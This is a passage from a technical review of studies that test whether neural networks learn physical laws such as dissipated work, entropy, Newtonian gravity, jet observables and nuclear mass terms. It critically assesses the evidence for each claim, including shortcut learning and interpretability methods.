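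Seif and colleagues showed that a convolutional network can compute the work exactly with only four filters, one for each arrangement of two neighbouring spins. The last layer adds up the agreeing pairs and subtracts the disagreeing ones. Training such a network tended to get stuck, and slightly larger filters that also span two time steps worked better. Beach and colleagues had a similar problem with vortices, as training from a random start never found the solution they had built by hand.

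The third approach was a *mixture of experts*, which deals with films from both experiments when nobody says which is which. One large network trained on everything did worse than the separate networks. The researchers therefore combined two experts, one for each kind of film, with a third network that estimates which kind it is looking at:

$$P(\text{forward}) = P(\text{forward} \mid \text{field})\,P(\text{field}) + P(\text{forward} \mid \text{coupling})\,P(\text{coupling}).$$

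If the third network assigns a 90% probability to the field changing, and the experts output 0.8 and 0.3, the result is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. The combination performed about as well as the individual networks. It reveals little about how the networks work internally, but it shows how much the good results depended on matching the architecture to the problem.

### A perfect score without the work

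Seif and colleagues report an exception. When they cooled the changing-field chain until the process was highly irreversible, logistic regression classified every film correctly but did not learn the work. They inverted the sigmoid to recover the network's internal value, which differed from the true work. The weights showed that the network relied on the spins around the middle of the film, when the field changes sign. At that moment the spins still point up in a forward film but already point down in a backward one.

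The training data explains this, because the network needs films with mixed evidence to learn the right weight for every moment, and these become extremely rare as dissipation grows. Under the bell-curve formula, if the mean dissipated work were 50 $kT$, only about 3 in 10 million forward films would look as if they were running backward. A training set of 12,000 films would almost certainly contain none. Any weighted sum that separates the two groups then has a loss near zero, so training does not steer the weights towards values that give the work.

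The usual checks on the output do not detect the problem, because the exact likelihood of every film in this regime is almost 0 or 1 and the network's answer matches it. The mistake appears only in the network's internal value. The same architecture computed the work at moderate temperatures, but here it relied on a *shortcut*, a regularity in the data that gives right answers without the intended physics. Its right answers on this easier task are therefore weaker evidence of a rediscovery than its answers at moderate temperatures.

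### What a calibrated guess already guarantees

The abstract of the published version, *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time* (2021), claims more broadly that the algorithm effectively "rediscovers the fluctuation theorem". Fluctuation theorems, which include Crooks's relation, compare the probabilities of opposite amounts of dissipation. In an interview for *A machine-learning algorithm that can infer the direction of the thermodynamic arrow* (2020), Seif said it was interesting that logistic regression, which is decades older than these theorems, leads to the same results.

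Sanderson, Petersen and Searles (2023), in *Machine learning a time-local fluctuation theorem for nonequilibrium steady states*, showed why some of this agreement is automatic. Call a network *calibrated* if, among all the films to which it gives a probability $p$, a fraction $p$ really do run forward. Now define

$$b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which for logistic regression is the weighted sum before the sigmoid. Calibration means that there are $e^b$ forward films for every backward film with the same $b$. Suppose also that playing a film in reverse changes the sign of $b$. Backward films with the value $b$ are then as common as forward films with the value $-b$, so

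$$\frac{P(b)}{P(-b)} = e^{b}$$

for forward films. This has the form of a fluctuation theorem, and the argument never mentions work or heat.

A network can satisfy the equation without being good at the task. One that always answers 1/2 is perfectly calibrated and satisfies it trivially, with $b = 0$ for every film. Minimising the usual loss pushes any classifier towards calibration, so a network whose output obeys a fluctuation theorem may have learned nothing specific about thermodynamics. The evidence for dissipated work has to come instead from accuracy at the theoretical limit, agreement film by film, and the weights.

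Sanderson and colleagues showed this on simulated fluids under constant driving, including one case where a trap dragged a particle through the fluid. Their network computed a single weighted sum of the dissipation at each moment. When they shuffled the order of the moments in every film, accuracy fell to the level possible using total dissipation alone, but the theorem held as well as before. Each time they retrained the network on the shuffled data, they got different weights.

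Their network was instead useful for short films cut from a longer process. For such films, the standard theorem for the total dissipation is only approximate, because what happens inside the film is correlated with what happened just before and after it. The network's value satisfied the theorem even for films of three simulation steps. Multiplying the total dissipation by one suitable number gave nearly the same result, and in one system 64 films were enough to find that number. Like Seif and colleagues, they had difficulty very far from equilibrium, where training would need an enormous number of films to include the rare ones that appear to violate the second law.

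The network can approximate the exact likelihood without a sigmoid. Seif and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with other functions, such as $\sin^2 z$, and added a hidden layer of 50 neurons. The network's output then matched the exact likelihood less closely but still roughly followed the curve.

### Entropy from snapshots of a gas

Kuroyanagi and Yuge (2025), in *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics*, gave a network two moments from a process instead of a whole film and had it identify the later one. They simulated 500 to 2,000 particles in an insulated two-dimensional box while a piston repeatedly compressed and expanded the gas. The particles followed Newton's laws, with no thermostat that could have introduced thermodynamics into the data. Each input was five images in quick succession, which together showed the particles' positions and speeds.

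The network was Siamese, like the one that Wetzel's team used for conserved quantities. Each copy reduces its input to a single number $\tilde{S}$, and the probability that the second input is the later one is

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\tilde{S}(X_1) - \tilde{S}(X_0)\right).$$

It chose correctly for 95.3% of test pairs. The natural candidate for $\tilde{S}$ is entropy, which never decreases in a large insulated system. Energy would not work because it can decrease. For example, the energy per particle might start at 1, rise to 2.1 when the piston halves the volume, and fall to 1.1 when the gas expands again. Ordering by energy would then put the last state before the compressed one. In a dilute two-dimensional gas, entropy increases with energy times volume, which goes from 1 to 1.05 to 1.1 and so gives the right order.

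To test this, Kuroyanagi and Yuge used axioms that Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason published in 1999. Entropy can be derived from these axioms, which concern a single relation: state $X$ comes before state $Y$ if some process in an insulated container can turn $X$ into $Y$. They took the network's ordering as this relation and checked whether it satisfied six axioms.

| Axiom | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
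| A state is equivalent to itself | Compare two gases with the same large-scale properties but different particle positions | $R^2 = 0.995$ |
| If $X$ precedes $Y$ and $Y$ precedes $Z$, then $X$ precedes $Z$ | None needed | True of any ordering by one number |
| Combining two ordered pairs preserves the order | Join half-images of compressed gases | 99.95% agreement |
| Shrinking both states preserves the order | Mask part of each image | 94.17% agreement |
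| Dividing a state leaves it equivalent | Insert a wall, then remove it | $R^2$ of about 0.995 |
| A tiny addition does not change the order | Embed a small piece of another gas | Agreement approaches 100% as the piece shrinks |

These results are weaker evidence for entropy than they look. The second axiom holds by construction, and any quantity that adds up over the parts of a system satisfies all six. Total energy would pass all these tests, although ranking the compressed and expanded gases by energy gives the wrong order.

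The direct comparison with entropy is more convincing. For this kind of gas, theory gives

$$S = Nk\ln\left[u\,(v - b)\right] + \text{constant},$$

where $N$ is the number of particles, $u$ and $v$ are the energy and volume per particle, and $b$ corrects for the particles' own size. For each value of $N$, a plot of $\tilde{S}$ against this formula was close to a straight line. Putting states in the right order would have allowed any increasing function of entropy, so the straight line is an additional finding. The network also has to use $\tilde{S}$, because nothing else reaches its output.

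The line's slope and offset differed between values of $N$. The axioms allow this because every training pair came from a single process with a fixed number of particles. Kuroyanagi and Yuge limit their claim to a dilute gas of repelling particles in equilibrium, far from any phase transition.

Lier (2025), in *Machine Learning the H-theorem*, tried a similar task away from equilibrium. He simulated 1,000 colliding disks that all start with the same speed in random directions. Collisions spread the speeds out until they follow the standard equilibrium distribution. During this process a quantity that Ludwig Boltzmann introduced in 1872,

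$$H = \int f(\mathbf{v})\ln f(\mathbf{v})\,d\mathbf{v},$$

falls and then levels off. Here $f(\mathbf{v})$ is the density of disks with velocity $\mathbf{v}$. Lier trained a network to give later states a larger number than earlier ones, and its output followed $H$ closely once he had flipped and rescaled it.

Lier chose the scale and offset separately for each run, which makes agreement much easier. Every run starts from the same speed and relaxes to the same distribution, so many quantities follow roughly this curve. The average speed, for example, falls from 0.12 to about 0.106 in the simulation's units and then stays there. Lier notes that showing whether the network learned a general property or only described one path to equilibrium would require other starting conditions. Kuroyanagi and Yuge's piston gave them a wider range of states, and they could compare many processes on a single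 line.

### Ten spins in a diamond

The work described so far used simulations, but *Machine learning the arrow of time in solid-state spins* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used measurements on a defect in a diamond. The system has one electron spin and nine nuclear spins from nearby carbon atoms. Measuring each spin gives 0 or 1, and 0 is the higher-energy state.

The electron starts cold, with an 88% chance of reading 1, and each nucleus starts hot, with an 88% chance of reading 0. In each of four steps, the electron exchanges energy with every nucleus in turn, and the researchers then measure all ten spins. A film is a table of 50 zeros and ones, five readings for each spin. The reverse process begins with the final state of the forward process and applies the opposite interactions. Without measurements, it would exactly undo the forward process, but each measurement destroys quantum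 information and raises the entropy.

Measurement in this system also disturbs the spins, so the researchers could not record a whole film in a single run. They ran single steps from many starting states and joined them by matching the outcome of one step to the start of the next, which produced 45,000 films of each kind. A convolutional network identified the direction of about 92% of test films. The clustering method *k-means*, which groups films around two average films without using labels, separated them with 90.6% accuracy. The boundary between two such groups is always flat, so a weighted sum of the readings does almost as well as the convolutional network.

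Meng and colleagues do not give a theoretical optimum, and they did not inspect what the network computes. They attribute the missing 8% to randomness and experimental imperfections. An optimum does follow from their protocol, however. With ideal measurements, every transition between successive readings has the same probability in a forward film as in a backward one. These factors cancel, which leaves

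$$P(\text{forward} \mid \text{film}) = \frac{\rho_{\text{start}}(x_0)}{\rho_{\text{start}}(x_0) + \rho_{\text{end}}(x_4)}.$$

Here $x_0$ and $x_4$ are the first and last sets of readings, and the two $\rho$'s are their probabilities at the start and end of the forward process. The three sets in between add no information.

If the four steps mix the energy completely, the best rule is to call a film "forward" when the electron's first reading is 1. That rule would be right for about 88% of forward films and 80% of backward ones, or 84% overall. With incomplete mixing, no classifier could exceed about 86%. This limit follows from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(P_{\text{forward}}/P_{\text{backward}})$ over forward films, which measures how distinguishable the two kinds of film are. *Identifying statistical indicators of temporal asymmetry using a data-driven approach* (2025)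 describes the divergence's link to entropy production. In this protocol, the divergence equals the rise in entropy, which is at most about 1.23 for the stated starting temperatures.

The reported 92% is higher than this ideal limit, so the real films probably differ in ways that the ideal protocol does not include. Readout errors may be one cause, because the researchers read the nuclei through the electron, and a reading of the electron is wrong about one time in eight. Each step starts from the recorded outcome of the previous one, so errors would accumulate and scramble the later readings, which would make the orderly start of a forward film easier to recognise. The network would still be detecting a direction in time, but some of the irreversibility would come from the apparatus.

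Meng and colleagues ran a control on simulated films in which measurements reveal the spins without disturbing them, and accuracy fell to about 50%. They regard this as compelling evidence that the network detects the irreversibility of measurement, but no classifier could have beaten chance, because the two kinds of film have identical statistics in that simulation. The control also removed both the effect of measurement and the hardware noise. Simulated films with ideal measurements and no other errors would separate the effect of measurement from that of noise.

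They also trained a diffusion model to generate new films. Averaged over many films, the generated energies and entropies matched the experiment at each step, and the average fidelity between the generated and measured states was about 0.982. These comparisons treat each step separately, so they do not test whether the transitions within a single film are physically possible.

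## Comparing networks with known formulas: gravity, particle jets and nuclear masses, 2020 to 2024

In the arrow-of-time study by Seif and colleagues, theory gave the correct output for every film. Between 2020 and 2024, other researchers compared trained networks with formulas that physicists use: Newton's law of gravity, a set of quantities for recognising jets of particles, and a formula for the masses of atomic nuclei. Newton's law is accurate enough to count as the right answer. The other two leave out some of the physics, so where a network disagrees with them, it may be more accurate. In each case, it also matters how many other formulas would have matched the network equally well.

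### Messages that act as forces

A *graph network* represents a system as a set of nodes joined by edges. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles from their masses, charges, positions and velocities. One small network, $\phi^e$, takes the properties of two particles and returns a list of numbers called a *message*. The messages sent to each particle are added up, and a second small network, $\phi^v$, converts the total into an acceleration:

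$$\mathbf{e}_{ij} = \phi^e(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}_i = \phi^v\Big(\mathbf{v}_i, \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{e}_{ij}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ lists the properties of particle $i$.

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages. Training doesn't require the messages to equal forces, but Cranmer and colleagues argue that the two must be closely related. If the predictions are exact for any number of particles, and we ignore the division by mass, $\phi^v$ must turn one neighbour's message into a force, and the sum of two neighbours' messages into the sum of two forces. A continuous function that always does this is linear. If messages have as many components as forces, each message is therefore a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotation or a stretch.

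They tested this on systems of four or eight particles, with several versions of the network. One had 100 message components, one had a bottleneck with two or three, and one had 100 components and a penalty on large messages. They took the message components that varied most and measured how well a linear combination of the true force components reproduced each one. The table gives the $R^2$ of these fits for two-dimensional systems, with the prediction error in brackets.

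| Force | 100 components | Bottleneck | 100 components with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/r$ | 0.000 (0.077) | 1.000 (0.069) | 1.000 (0.079) |
| $1/r^2$ | 0.004 (1.6) | 0.993 (1.6) | 0.990 (1.2) |
| Spring | 0.032 (0.047) | 1.000 (0.046) | 1.000 (0.045) |
| Electric charges | 0.016 (49) | 0.947 (50) | 0.004 (52) |

The unrestricted network predicted about as well as the others, so low error again did not show whether the messages could be read as forces. By the argument above, the force should still be a linear combination of all 100 components, even though the network's $R^2$ was near zero. The largest components could also contain other numbers that $\phi^v$ cancels or ignores, and these would worsen the fit. A linear probe that predicts the force from the whole message would show whether the force is there.

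### Choosing one formula from a list

Cranmer and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on 5,000 examples of the largest message component. The program returned the best formula it had found at each level of complexity, which is roughly the number of variables, constants and operations. They chose the formula with the largest value of

$$\text{score} = -\frac{\Delta \ln(\text{error})}{\Delta(\text{complexity})},$$

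where $\Delta$ is the change from the next simpler formula on the list. For the $1/r$ force in two dimensions, the correct message component is a combination of $m_2\Delta x/r^2$ and $m_2\Delta y/r^2$, where $m_2$ is the mass of the other particle and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are its distances along the two axes. Their list included these formulas, from which the scores follow.

| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
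|---|---|---|---|
| $-15.6\,m_2\Delta x/r^2$ | 10 | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| $(\Delta y - 15.6\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 12 | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| $(10.7\,\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| $(4.59\,m_2\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 16 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| $(4.55\,m_2\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2 - 0.238$ | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The rule picks the correct formula, although three longer ones on the list fit slightly better. All three are the correct formula plus small corrections, so the choice hardly affects the physics. The rule is less reliable for the $1/r^2$ force. Given the listed errors, it narrowly favours $-142\,m_2\Delta y/r^3$, which depends correctly on mass and distance but leaves out one of the two directions. A longer formula with both directions had about a ninth of the error.

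Cranmer and colleagues tested symbolic regression on four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. It recovered the correct law in all eight cases with the bottleneck, in six with the penalty, and in none with the unrestricted network. It also failed when they applied it directly to the particle data. They say the network helps because it splits the search into parts. If there are a billion candidates for the message and a billion for the next step, a direct search must consider $10^{18}$ combinations, while separate searches consider only two billion candidates in total.

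They also applied the method to a problem with no known formula, predicting how dense a clump of dark matter is from the clumps around it. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula designed by hand. When they left the densest 20% of clumps out of training, the formula's error on those clumps was 0.089 and the network's was 0.142. These results are good evidence that the formula is useful, but they can't show that it is correct, because there is no known formula to compare it with.

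### The solar system without the masses

The networks in those simulations received the masses as inputs. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) withheld the masses and used data from the real solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than $10^{18}$ kg) from NASA's HORIZONS service, at 30-minute intervals from January 1980 to January 2013. They used the first 30 years for training and the last three for validation.

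These trajectories come from HORIZONS, an ephemeris, or table of calculated positions. Its makers fit a model of the solar system to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements, then use the model to calculate each body's position. Lemos and colleagues describe the trajectories as observations. They are realistic, but the model that produced them already contains a law of gravity.

Each body had one trainable number $v_i$, and a small network $f$ calculated an interaction for each pair. The predicted acceleration was

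$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{f}_{ij}, \qquad \mathbf{f}_{ji} = -\mathbf{f}_{ij}.$$

The division by $v_i$ expresses Newton's second law, and the opposite signs express his third. The interaction depended on the displacement between two bodies, not their absolute positions, so the law was the same everywhere in space. Lemos and colleagues randomly rotated the data during training to encourage the network to treat all directions alike. They also used logarithms of distances and forces, because both vary enormously across the solar system.

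These assumptions also determine what $v_i$ can represent. For two isolated bodies, the equations require $v_1 a_1 = v_2 a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the sizes of their accelerations. The true masses satisfy the same equation, so $v_1/v_2 = m_1/m_2$, and setting the Sun's value to 1 fixes the scale. $v_i$ therefore can't be the square of the mass or some other function of it, as an ordinary latent variable could.

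The method can estimate a body's mass only if the body noticeably affects others. Under gravity, a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so the only evidence of its mass is its pull on its neighbours. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and the moons of Mars were too small to include, so the masses of these planets were hard to estimate. Over ten training runs, the learned masses had an average error of about 9.1%, with larger errors for bodies with less gravitational influence.

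For the symbolic regression, Lemos and colleagues used 500 examples of the learned interaction and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The program tested more than a hundred million formulas. The one with the highest score was

$$\mathbf{F} = -\frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf{r},$$

which is Newton's law, since $\mathbf{r}$ has length $r$. They then replaced the small network with this formula and trained the masses and $G$ again. The average error in the masses fell to about 1.6%. The original network's orbits had drifted from the true ones after several months, but the formula with the new masses did as well over the three validation years as Newton's law with the true masses.

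The improvement in the masses is good evidence for the formula, because the true masses were not used in the training or the formula search. In the first round, the trainable numbers presumably compensated for errors in the interaction network. A wrong formula would probably have distorted them too.

However, the choice of Newton's law depended on its simplicity, because a longer formula on the list, with a complexity of 17 instead of 13, gave orbits that overlapped perfectly with Newton's. The four permitted operations also allow only whole-number powers of distance, so the search could not have found a force that falls as $r^{-2.01}$. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result required Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, and that the scoring rule needs more study. Other researchers later trained transformers on orbits without building in this structure, and the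 transformers did not yield Newton's law.

### Ranking pairs of particle jets

Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce *jets*, narrow sprays of particles. A fast W boson can decay into two quarks whose sprays merge into one jet with two dense cores. A jet from one quark or gluon usually has one core. Physicists have designed many quantities, called *observables*, to distinguish these two kinds of jet. The most useful is the jet's mass, which for W jets clusters around the mass of the W boson.

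Earlier work had found that a convolutional network trained on images of jets did slightly better than six observables combined. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, looked for the information behind this advantage. The network's output could be any increasing function of an observable and still lead to the same decisions, so they compared rankings instead of values. Take a random W jet $x$ and a random ordinary jet $x'$. The *average decision ordering* of two classifiers is the probability that both rank the pair in the same order:

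$$\mathrm{ADO}[f,g] = P\Big[\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)\big(g(x)-g(x')\big) > 0\Big].$$

It is 1 when the two classifiers agree completely and 1/2 when they are unrelated. (If it is below 1/2, reversing one of the classifiers raises it above 1/2.) The standard measure of accuracy, the *area under the curve* (AUC), is the probability that a single classifier ranks the W jet higher.

Here is an example with two W jets and two ordinary ones.

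| Jet | Network's output | Observable |
|---|---|---|
| W jet 1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| W jet 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Ordinary jet 1 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Ordinary jet 2 | 0.2 | 4 |

Pairing each W jet with each ordinary jet gives four pairs. The network wrongly ranks ordinary jet 1 above W jet 2, and the observable wrongly ranks ordinary jet 2 above W jet 2. Each gets three pairs right, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But they agree only on the two pairs that contain W jet 1, so their ADO is 0.5. Two classifiers can therefore have the same AUC while relying on different information.

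Faucett and colleagues used five million simulated jets, half of them from W bosons. The observables $C_2$ and $D_2$ are ratios that compare the energy pattern among triples of particles with that among pairs. The observable $\tau_{21}$ measures how much better two cores describe the jet than one does.

| Classifier | AUC | ADO with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | 0.898 | 0.807 |
| $D_2$ (two versions) | 0.790 and 0.807 | 0.743 and 0.762 |
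| $C_2$ (two versions) | 0.660 and 0.604 | 0.584 and 0.548 |
| $\tau_{21}$ | 0.662 | 0.600 |
| All six combined | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| All six and one new observable | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| Convolutional network | 0.9531 | 1 |

A small network that received only the six observables ranked 97.1% of pairs in the same order as the convolutional network. To explain the rest, Faucett and colleagues searched 7,545 energy flow polynomials, a family of observables from Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler's *Energy flow polynomials* (2017). Each polynomial is a sum over groups of particles, and each group contributes the product of its members' shares of the momentum and the angles between them. Faucett and colleagues extended the family by raising the momentum shares to various powers.

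They considered only the pairs that the network and the six observables ranked differently, and chose the polynomial that agreed most often with the network on those pairs. The winner was

$$\sum_{a,b,c,d} \sqrt{\theta_{ab}\,\theta_{ac}\,\theta_{ad}\,\theta_{bc}}\;\big(z_a z_b z_c z_d\big)^2,$$

where $z$ is a particle's share of the momentum (strictly, the share in one cell of the detector) and $\theta$ is the angle between two of them. Squaring the shares gives more weight to the most energetic particles. Adding this observable to the other six closed the gap in accuracy, but the ADO stayed at 0.971. The two classifiers were now about equally accurate, yet they still ranked about 3% of pairs differently.

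In their table of results, Faucett and colleagues do not compare two copies of the network trained from different random starts. Two such copies would also disagree on some pairs, so it is hard to know how much of the 3% comes from physics that the observables miss.

Many other polynomials would have done as well. The top-ranked polynomial matched the network on 62.07% of the disputed pairs, and the next two, one of which is just the number of particles in the jet, each matched it on 62.05%. Each of the top ten raised the AUC to between 0.9522 and 0.9528, and even the polynomial ranked 3,519th raised it to 0.9524. Faucett and colleagues suggest that a classifier can improve by describing either W jets or ordinary jets better, with much the same effect on its decisions.

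In a second search, they started with only the jet's mass and its momentum across the beam, and added polynomials one at a time. Seven were enough to match the network's accuracy, with an ADO of 0.974. Most had little in common with the established observables. Because two very different lists reproduce about 97% of the network's rankings, neither can be taken as a description of what the network computes. The method compares only outputs and does not examine the network's activations.

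Guiding the search with a trained network is still a useful way to find observables. When Faucett and colleagues instead chose polynomials without the network, based on how well the polynomials corrected wrong rankings, the AUC never rose above 0.951. Some ordinary jets look more like W jets than some real W jets do, and no classifier can rank those pairs correctly. Searching without the network wasted effort on these pairs, whereas the trained network directed the search towards pairs that could be ranked correctly. *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets* (2022) reused the method on a network for a different kind of jet, but this does not check the original result.

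### Terms of the nuclear mass formula

An atomic nucleus with $Z$ protons and $N$ neutrons weighs less than its separate parts, and the difference corresponds to its *binding energy*, the energy needed to pull it apart. The *semi-empirical mass formula*, which dates from 1935, estimates this energy by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With $A = N + Z$, it is

$$E_B = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C\frac{Z^2 - Z}{A^{1/3}} - a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta(N,Z).$$

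The volume term comes from the attraction between neighbouring particles, and the surface term corrects for particles at the edge, which have fewer neighbours. The third term accounts for the electric repulsion between protons, and the fourth lowers the binding energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. The pairing term $\delta$ is positive when both numbers are even and negative when both are odd. For iron-56, with typical coefficients, the terms are about 885, −268, −121, −7 and +2 MeV. They add up to 491 MeV, and the measured binding energy is 492 MeV.

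The formula leaves out *shell effects*, which make nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 and 82, unusually stable. *Statistical learnability of nuclear masses* (2019) notes that the errors of most mass models form arches at these numbers. It also finds that the data determine the pairing coefficient poorly, which is why physicists use several versions of that term.

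Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks on the binding energies and other properties of 3,363 nuclei. The networks represented each possible value of the proton number $Z$ and the neutron number $N$ by its own list of trainable numbers, called an *embedding*, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50. After training, the embeddings lay in numerical order along a helix in their main principal components, with even and odd numbers separated.

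Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that principal component analysis can produce waves and spirals from smooth data that contains none, so they fitted a helix to the embeddings and changed its shape. Lengthening it shifted the predicted energies by a constant, which they compare to the volume term. Widening it made the energy fall more steeply on either side of the most stable nucleus, much as a larger fourth term would. These results are evidence that the network uses the positions along the helix, but weaker evidence that the helix corresponds to individual terms.

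They also found that networks with better-ordered embeddings and a clearer split between even and odd numbers made better predictions for unseen nuclei. But they varied the share of nuclei used for training from 10% to 90% in that experiment, so training on more data may have improved both the embeddings and the predictions.

The comparison with the formula used the second-last layer, whose activations determine the output through a simple weighted sum. Kitouni and colleagues calculated the principal components of these activations and compared each one with each physical term, using the cosine similarity

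$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ list the values of the component and the term for every $N$ and $Z$. The first component resembled the volume term, the fifth the shell correction and the seventh the pairing term. They conclude that they "(re)discovered the liquid drop model of nuclear physics" and found hints of the shell model.

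The match with the volume term is weak evidence for that, because many quantities grow with the size of the nucleus. If the nuclei were spread evenly over all values of $A$, the cosine similarity between the volume term $A$ and the surface term $A^{2/3}$ would be 0.99, so a component that resembles one must resemble the other. Principal component analysis also could not have separated the two terms, because it produces uncorrelated components and these terms are almost perfectly correlated.

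The other two matches are more specific. A pattern that alternates between even and odd numbers, or has steps at the magic numbers, is unlikely to appear just because energy grows with size. But any version of the pairing term alternates in the same way, so the match cannot show which version the network approximates. Kitouni and colleagues also chose the most similar pairs from many components and terms and called the matches "visually compelling". Repeating the search on an untrained network or with made-up terms would show how often such matches arise by chance.

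Kitouni and colleagues showed that a few principal components recover most of the network's accuracy, so the leading components matter to its predictions. This does not show that the liquid-drop terms are the only way to describe these components. Kitouni and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the second-to-last layer and obtained a new formula that predicted binding energies better than the semi-empirical formula but was harder to interpret. Symbolic regression applied directly to the nuclear data did not do as well.

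## Transformers that predict oscillators and orbits, 2024 to 2026

The graph networks that recovered Newton's law of gravity were designed to represent each body's mass as a separate number and to obey his second and third laws of motion. A transformer receives a sequence, such as a list of positions, and predicts the next item without any of that built-in structure.

Each item in the sequence enters the transformer as a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention step adds to each list a weighted mix of the lists from earlier items, and a small network then processes each list separately. After the last layer, each item's list gives the prediction for the next item. Training compares these predictions with the real sequence at every point. To predict further ahead, a researcher appends the prediction to the sequence and runs the transformer again. The *context length* is the number of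 recent items the transformer can use.

This procedure doesn't require the network to calculate a force or an energy. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups tested whether the network does so anyway. They reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they used different tests.

### Three ways to advance a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied the harmonic oscillator, for example a mass on a spring. Its position $x$ obeys

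$$\ddot{x} + 2\gamma\dot{x} + \omega_0^2 x = 0,$$

where $\gamma$ is the damping and $\omega_0$ is the natural frequency. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers, on 5,000 simulated series of 65 positions and velocities. In the main experiments there was no damping. The frequency and the time step $\Delta t$ differed between series and were not part of the input, so a network had to infer what it needed from the earlier items.

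They suspected that the transformers would use a numerical method instead of the textbook solution. With the velocity $v$ as a second variable, the state $(x, v)$ changes at a rate of $\mathbf{A}$ times the state, where $\mathbf{A}$ is a two-by-two matrix built from $\gamma$ and $\omega_0$. They considered three methods, each of which needs a different *intermediate*, a quantity that the network must calculate on the way from input to output.

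| Method | How it finds the next state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Adds up several earlier states and their rates of change, with fixed weights | $\mathbf{A}\Delta t$ |
| Taylor expansion | Applies the terms $(\mathbf{A}\Delta t)^j/j!$ to the latest state, up to some $j$, and adds them | $(\mathbf{A}\Delta t)^j$ |
| Matrix exponential | Multiplies the latest state by one matrix | $e^{\mathbf{A}\Delta t}$ |

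Only the matrix exponential is exact. For an undamped spring it is

$$e^{\mathbf{A}\Delta t} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega_0\Delta t & \sin(\omega_0\Delta t)/\omega_0 \\ -\omega_0\sin\omega_0\Delta t & \cos\omega_0\Delta t \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose $\omega_0 = 1$ and the mass starts at rest at $x = 1$. After a time step of 1, the exact position is 0.540, and a Taylor expansion up to $j = 3$ gives 0.5. After a time step of 3, the exact position is −0.990 and the expansion gives −3.5. The training data included time steps of up to a full period, so the approximate methods would often have failed badly.

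### Four criteria for saying that a method is in use

Kantamneni and colleagues developed their criteria on an easier task, in which a network sees pairs of numbers related by $y = wx$ and must infer $w$. They propose that a network uses a method if:

1. a probe can recover the method's intermediate from the activations;
2. networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better;
3. the intermediate explains almost all the variation in some layer's activations;
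4. changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

The paper describes the third criterion as weak causal evidence, but it is a correlation, because it doesn't involve changing anything inside the network. The fourth criterion does, and it is hard to pass. On the easy task, the intervention succeeded fully in 4 of the 25 networks, partly in 5 and not at all in 16. A network can also solve that task without calculating $w$, because the answer $(y_1/x_1)\,x_2$ equals $(x_2/x_1)\,y_1$, which uses the ratio of the two $x$ values instead of $w$.

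The table shows the results for the spring. The third row gives the largest share of variation that the intermediate explained in any layer. The fourth row shows how many networks still predicted better than guessing the average after the researchers replaced a layer's activations with a version calculated from the intermediate alone.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion ($j = 3$) | Matrix exponential |
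|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoding ($R^2$) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that passed the intervention | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The matrix exponential did best on every criterion. The errors after this intervention were about ten times smaller than for the other two methods, which is stronger evidence than beating a guess. Kantamneni and colleagues then built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. The other two intermediates scored about as well on these as in the real networks, so their scores are probably by-products of the matrix exponential.

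This is good evidence that the networks contain something close to $e^{\mathbf{A}\Delta t}$, but it leaves room for a fourth method. The positions of an undamped spring also obey

$$x_{n+1} = 2\cos(\omega_0\Delta t)\,x_n - x_{n-1},$$

and so do the velocities. This rule is exact for any time step and needs only the cosine, which is one of the entries in the matrix. An intervention that inserts the whole matrix inserts the cosine too, so it would succeed with either method. Changing the sine entries while leaving the cosine alone would distinguish them. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other methods working alongside the matrix exponential.

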